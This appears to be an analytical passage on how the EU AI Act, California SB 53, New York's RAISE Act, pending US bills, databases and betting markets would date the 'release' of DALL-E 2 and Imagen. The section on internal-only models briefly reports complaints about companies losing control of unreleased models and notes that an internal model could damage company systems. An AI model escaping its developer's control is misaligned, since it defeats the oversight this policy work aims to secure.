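The EU AI Act's *Article 3* avoids the word "release" and defines three other terms:

- "Making available on the market" means supplying an AI system or general-purpose model for distribution or use in the EU "in the course of a commercial activity", whether or not anyone pays.
- "Placing on the market" means doing this for the first time.
- "Putting into service" means supplying an AI system to an organization for its first use, or starting to use it oneself in the EU, for its intended purpose.

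The European Commission published guidelines in July 2025 with examples of how a company can place a general-purpose model on the market. According to the law firm Freshfields, the examples are offering the model through an API, a cloud service, a phone app or a chatbot on a website, putting it in a public repository, and handing over a physical copy. None of these examples requires a minimum number of users or open sign-up, so a limited preview could count as placing a model on the market.

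For DALL-E 2, the date depends on whether the preview was a commercial activity. Under the Act, it could be commercial even though it was free. OpenAI called the model a research project and didn't let users sell their pictures, which suggests the preview wasn't commercial, but a regulator could have pointed out that OpenAI hoped to sell access later. If the preview was commercial and included someone in the EU, OpenAI placed DALL-E 2 on the market in April 2022. Otherwise, it did so when the paid beta began on 20 July, assuming the beta included someone in the EU.

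Google's city and monster demos would not have counted, because the app meant to host them was available in six countries, none in the EU. The earliest plausible date for Imagen is therefore 10 May 2023, when Google added it to its cloud service for approved customers.

Article 2 of the Act also excludes models developed and used solely for scientific research, as well as research and testing done before a model reaches the market. The definition of a general-purpose model leaves out models used for research or prototyping "before they are placed on the market". Companies can also test a system temporarily in real-world conditions without placing it on the market, if they meet certain requirements. These exemptions could have covered Imagen for as long as Google used it only for research. But the exemption for work before a model reaches the market doesn't settle whether OpenAI's "research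 preview" had already placed DALL-E 2 on the market, because it applies only until that happens.

According to SCL's *European Commission issues guidance for general-purpose AI models under the AI Act* (2025), the Commission's guidelines count a model as general-purpose if it took more than $10^{23}$ operations to train and can generate language, or images or video from text. It is unclear whether Imagen would have qualified, because the 256 chips used for its first stage would have taken over 16 days at full speed to do that many operations, and probably more than a month in practice. The European Commission describes the guidelines as not legally binding, and gives companies until 2 August 2027 to comply for models that were on the market before August 2025. OpenAI retired DALL-E 2 well before that deadline.

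### Deploying a model in California and New York

California's SB 53, a law on the most powerful AI models, defines "deploy" as making a model "available to a third party" to run, change, copy or build into another program (AGORA's copy of the law, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). Making a model available doesn't count as deployment if the primary purpose is to develop or evaluate it.

This exception clearly covers the 23 researchers whom OpenAI invited in February 2022 to look for flaws in DALL-E 2. It may also cover the preview that began in April, but that is less clear. OpenAI wanted to learn from its first users, but many of them were just making art. By 18 May, when they had made 3 million images, it would have been hard to argue that evaluation was still the primary purpose. After 20 July, when OpenAI began selling credits to a much larger group, it would have been very hard.

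SB 53 requires a developer to publish a report on a new model before or when deploying it. The report must include the model's "release date", but the law doesn't define that term. If SB 53 had applied to DALL-E 2, OpenAI could have deployed the model in April and given September as the release date.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) says the governor signed an amended version in March 2026 that closely follows California's law, so it would probably give similar release dates. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) says the act applies to developers that make their models available in New York, but Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* quotes a broader phrase, models "developed, deployed, or operating"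 in the state. The difference could matter for a company that runs a model only in its own New York office.

### What would need approval under the bills in Congress?

Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December 2026, according to a press release carried by Targeted News Service. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the bill would require government approval before a company releases an advanced model. How much the requirement would achieve depends on what counts as a release. If limited previews count, OpenAI would have needed approval for DALL-E 2 by April 2022, whereas a rule that counts only open sign-up would have let it admit 1.5 million people before seeking approval.

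Hashim and colleagues also describe two competing proposals. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would have government evaluators test models before "internal or external deployment", so even use by a company's own staff could require a test. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act is less strict. The July version, summarized in the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Frontier Act Section by Section* (2026), would require developers to publish information before or when they deploy a model. Large developers would also have to explain how they make decisions about internal use. Trahan has since revised the bill.

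A fourth bill, the CLEAR Act, would require developers to notify the Register of Copyrights before the "public release" of a new generative model (Office of Senator Schiff, 2026). A preview for 200 chosen people probably wouldn't count as a public release, but a beta with a million people might. For DALL-E 2, the notice would have been due by 28 September 2022 at the latest, when anyone could sign up.

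### Databases and bets

Epoch AI, a research group with a widely used database of AI models, records how accessible each model is. Its categories are unreleased, hosted access without an API, API access, and three kinds of open weights, distinguished by license. DALL-E 2 was in the hosted category for most of 2022 and moved to the API category on 3 November. Imagen was unreleased until Google offered its first demos, or until May 2023 if those demos were too narrow to count.

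The database also gives each model a publication date, which can be the date of a paper, an announcement or a release. This is reasonable for a researcher who wants to know when a method first appeared. But someone who sees "API access" next to a date in April 2022 could easily conclude that developers had an API for DALL-E 2 seven months before they did.

In its 2025 questions about release dates, the betting site Polymarket commonly counted a model as released only if it was publicly accessible. An open beta counted, and so did a waitlist that anyone could join, as long as the company kept admitting people from it. Private access did not count. DALL-E 2 arguably met this standard on 18 May 2022, when OpenAI began admitting up to 1,000 people a week from its waitlist, although most people on the list still couldn't use it.

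An unclear rule makes a forecast hard to interpret. Suppose a forecaster sees a 40% chance that a company will open a model to the public by the deadline, and a 50% chance that it will offer only a limited preview. If $r$ is the chance that the judge accepts a preview as a release, the chance of a "yes" is

$$0.4 + 0.5r$$

Two people who agree completely about the company's plans could still give forecasts anywhere from 40% to 90%, depending on what they count as a release. For example, about 20 partners had access to GPT-5.6 by the end of June 2026, but the public did not, so a bet on its "release" by 30 June could have been settled either way.

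Scott Alexander's bet on image models had a much looser rule. According to Astral Codex Ten, one of the bettors had to be able to use the model, "or convince someone else who has access to help us". Alexander could choose which model was best. DALL-E 2 would have qualified in April 2022, and Imagen qualified in September, after Alexander had persuaded a Google employee to run the prompts. If he had had a friend on the Imagen team, he might have got the pictures in May. The rule makes sense for a bet about what AI can do, since the best model may not be public, but the date it gives depends on who the bettors know.

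The dispute over Alexander's first claim to have won was mostly about the pictures, not about Imagen being closed. It led to a separate forecasting question, Metaculus' *In 2023, will an image model win Scott Alexander’s bet on compositionality* (2022), with Edwin Chen of Surge AI as the judge. Forecasters there put the chance of success at 90%, but Chen judged DALL-E 3's pictures to be one scene short, so the answer was no.

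Naming a judge gives a question a clear answer, but forecasters then have to predict the judge's decision as well as the technology. They also had to consider which models Chen could test. If a company kept a better image model private in 2023, the model's pictures could have changed the result only if somebody showed them to Chen.

### The dates side by side

The table applies each rule to the two models. Where Google offered only a later version, the date is for that version.

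| Rule | DALL-E 2 | Imagen |
|---|---|---|
| Announcement | 6 April 2022 | 23 May 2022 |
| First outside use | February 2022, by invited testers | After 2 November 2022 in the themed demos, or May 2023 with customers' own prompts |
| EU: placing on the market | April 2022, or 20 July if the preview was not commercial | May 2023 at the earliest |
| EU: putting into service for own use | Unknown | Unknown |
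| California: deploying (New York probably similar) | April 2022, or 20 July if the preview was an evaluation | After 2 November 2022, or May 2023 if the demos were an evaluation |
| MONITOR Act: release | April to September 2022, depending on the definition | November 2022 to early 2024, depending on the definition |
| CLEAR Act: public release | 28 September 2022, or 20 July if the beta was public | Early 2024, with Imagen 2 |
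| Polymarket's usual rule in 2025 | 18 May 2022 if the waitlist counted, otherwise 28 September | Early 2024, with Imagen 2 |
| Alexander's bet | April 2022 | September 2022 |
| Open sign-up | 28 September 2022 | Never for the 2022 model; early 2024 for Imagen 2 |
| Downloadable weights | Never | Never |

The dates for Imagen vary more because Google left a long gap between publishing the paper and offering a product. Google also kept the name "Imagen" for later models, so someone who asks when it released Imagen may mean the model in the 2022 paper or any model with that name. The answer could be "never" for the first and 2024 for the second.

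### The case for first outside use

A company fully controls who uses a model only until someone outside gets access. If the model is dangerous enough, even a few outside users can do serious harm. Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organizations, but one careless or malicious person at any of them could have used it to find security flaws to exploit. Under a rule based on open sign-up, the model would have counted as unreleased during that time.

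Counting from first outside use also prevents a company from delaying its obligations by calling a large service a "preview". California's definition of "deploy" mostly follows this approach.

But this rule dates DALL-E 2's release to February 2022, when the first outsiders had access and the public didn't yet know the model existed. Almost nobody would say OpenAI released it then. The public may also be unable to check such a date, since testers often sign confidentiality agreements.

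If inviting one tester counted as a release, companies would have a reason to invite fewer testers. California avoids this by excluding evaluation, but then someone has to decide when a preview stops being an evaluation. A company could call its first 10,000 customers evaluators, and a regulator would need to know what those customers were actually doing.

It can also be unclear who the user is. Alexander chose the prompts for Imagen and received the pictures, but a Google employee ran the model. If that counts as outside use, so does a reporter suggesting prompts during a demonstration at a company's office. If it doesn't, an outsider can benefit from a model for months without being counted as a user.

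### The case for open sign-up

Open sign-up is closest to what most people expect when they read that a company has released a product. It is also easy to check, because anyone can try to create an account. Customers planning a purchase and bettors who want to avoid disputes have good reasons to prefer it.

For DALL-E 2, the rule gives a clear date, 28 September 2022. By then the model had 1.5 million users, and it would be odd for a law to ignore them all because the company still had a waitlist. A company could avoid regulation by keeping its waitlist indefinitely and approving almost everyone on it.

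Sign-up is also rarely open to everyone. In 2024, Google made Imagen 2 available in its chatbot in most countries, but only in English. Other services require payment or exclude users in certain countries. A rule could require only that anyone in a given country have access, but a model's release date would then vary by country. The EU's rules already work this way, since they count only supply within the EU.

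Some people use a model without signing up for it. They might use an app built on its API or see pictures a business made with it. Access can also end soon after it begins, as it did with Claude Fable 5.

### The case for downloadable weights

A developer can't recall published weights, so a regulator worried about irreversible decisions would want to act before publication. The publication date is also usually easy to establish, because the file appears on a public website.

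The policy writer Dean W. Ball uses "release" in a similar sense in a draft statute. The draft has four "distribution modes": open-weights release, open-source release, hosted inference and on-device distribution. Only the two modes in which people can download the model's weights have "release" in their names. Hosted inference means that the model runs on the provider's computers and people use it through an API or a website.

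Requiring downloadable weights would lead to absurd results as a general definition, though. Under that definition, OpenAI would never have released DALL-E 2, even though 3 million people had used it by November 2022. Grok posted millions of sexualized images in January 2026 without anyone having to download its weights. A safety law that applied only to downloadable models would not have covered this, or most of the models people use every day.

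The dates can be unclear. Stability AI gave Stable Diffusion's weights to researchers before the public launch, and somebody leaked them. A rule would have to specify whether a leak, or access for a thousand approved researchers, counts as a release. It would also have to specify which weights must be published. Stability AI held back the final upscaling stage when it published DeepFloyd IF. Google had already published the text encoder that contained more than half of Imagen's parameters, but people wouldn't call Imagen half released for that reason.

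### The case for a description instead of a yes or no

Describing who could use a model, how, and from when can avoid many of these problems. For example, DALL-E 2 was available to selected people from April 2022, to anyone through a website from September, and to developers through an API from November, but OpenAI never published the weights. An artist, a programmer and a safety researcher can each find what they need in that description. Epoch AI's categories, Ball's distribution modes and Irene Solaiman's six levels of access are attempts to standardize such descriptions.

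Lawmakers could also set different duties for different kinds of access. A company might have to report its safety tests before a limited preview, get approval before opening a service to the public, and meet stricter conditions before publishing weights.

The categories can still hide important differences. Under Ball's draft, DALL-E 2 was "hosted inference" both when it had 200 outside users and when it had 3 million. Epoch AI separates an API from a website, but not an invitation-only website from one that anyone can join. More categories would help, but they would make the system harder to use, and people would disagree about borderline cases, such as Google's demo that let people use Imagen for almost nothing except drawing monsters.

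A description of access probably wouldn't replace "releases" in headlines, and it also gets out of date. As of December 2026, DALL-E 2 is not available in any form, so its current status can't be used to work out what access people had in 2022. A database would need a start and end date for every kind of access, and someone would have to keep checking them.

Even with a graded system, laws and bets need a yes or no, because a judge has to decide whether a company broke the law and one of the bettors has to pay. The people who write the rule must still choose which level of access counts as a release. Having named levels to choose from makes it harder to leave the question open by accident, as California did when it required a "release date" without defining it.

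### Models used only inside the company

A model that only its developer uses has no release date under the rules of first outside use, open sign-up or downloadable weights. In a graded description it can count as "unreleased", but so can a stored model that nobody has run for a year. Internal use can have serious effects, for example if a model damages the company's systems or helps build a more capable successor.

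Several of the new laws and bills therefore treat internal use separately. Large developers in California must explain how they review risks before they deploy a model "or use it extensively internally". They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. In September 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and other organizations wrote to Senate leaders to ask for more examination of models before companies deploy them, "both internally and externally". The groups complained that companies had not been fully transparent about incidents in which they lost control of unreleased models.

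California's definition would count Claude Mythos Preview as deployed in April 2026, when selected partners got access. The six weeks of internal use before that could have fallen entirely between two quarterly summaries. Under the SAFE AI Act's approach, by contrast, government evaluators would have tested the model before its internal deployment in February, but most of the bill's measures would not take effect until 18 months after it became law.

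The EU's rules also cover some internal use. A company can put an AI system into service by using it itself, though the definition of "putting into service" doesn't mention standalone general-purpose models. For those models, the Act's introductory text excludes purely internal processes if those processes aren't essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights. Google's researchers could probably have continued to experiment with Imagen under this exclusion. If Google had used Imagen to make advertisements for European customers, it might have placed the model on the market without giving outsiders access to it.

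Any rule for internal use has to distinguish testing a model from using it for work. Every developer runs a new model as soon as training ends, at least to test it. Requiring approval before that first run would prevent the company from collecting the evidence that a regulator needs. California relies on "extensively" and the EU on a system's "intended purpose", and neither phrase has an obvious threshold. For example, ten engineers might spend a week checking a model for errors, keep some of the code it wrote, and then recommend it to a thousand colleagues.

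Outsiders usually can't observe when a company's staff get access to a model. Anthropic published the date its staff got Mythos Preview, but OpenAI and Google don't appear to have published one for DALL-E 2 and Imagen. OpenAI set aside 200 of the 400 places in DALL-E 2's first preview for its employees, so as many people may have been using the model inside the company as outside it.
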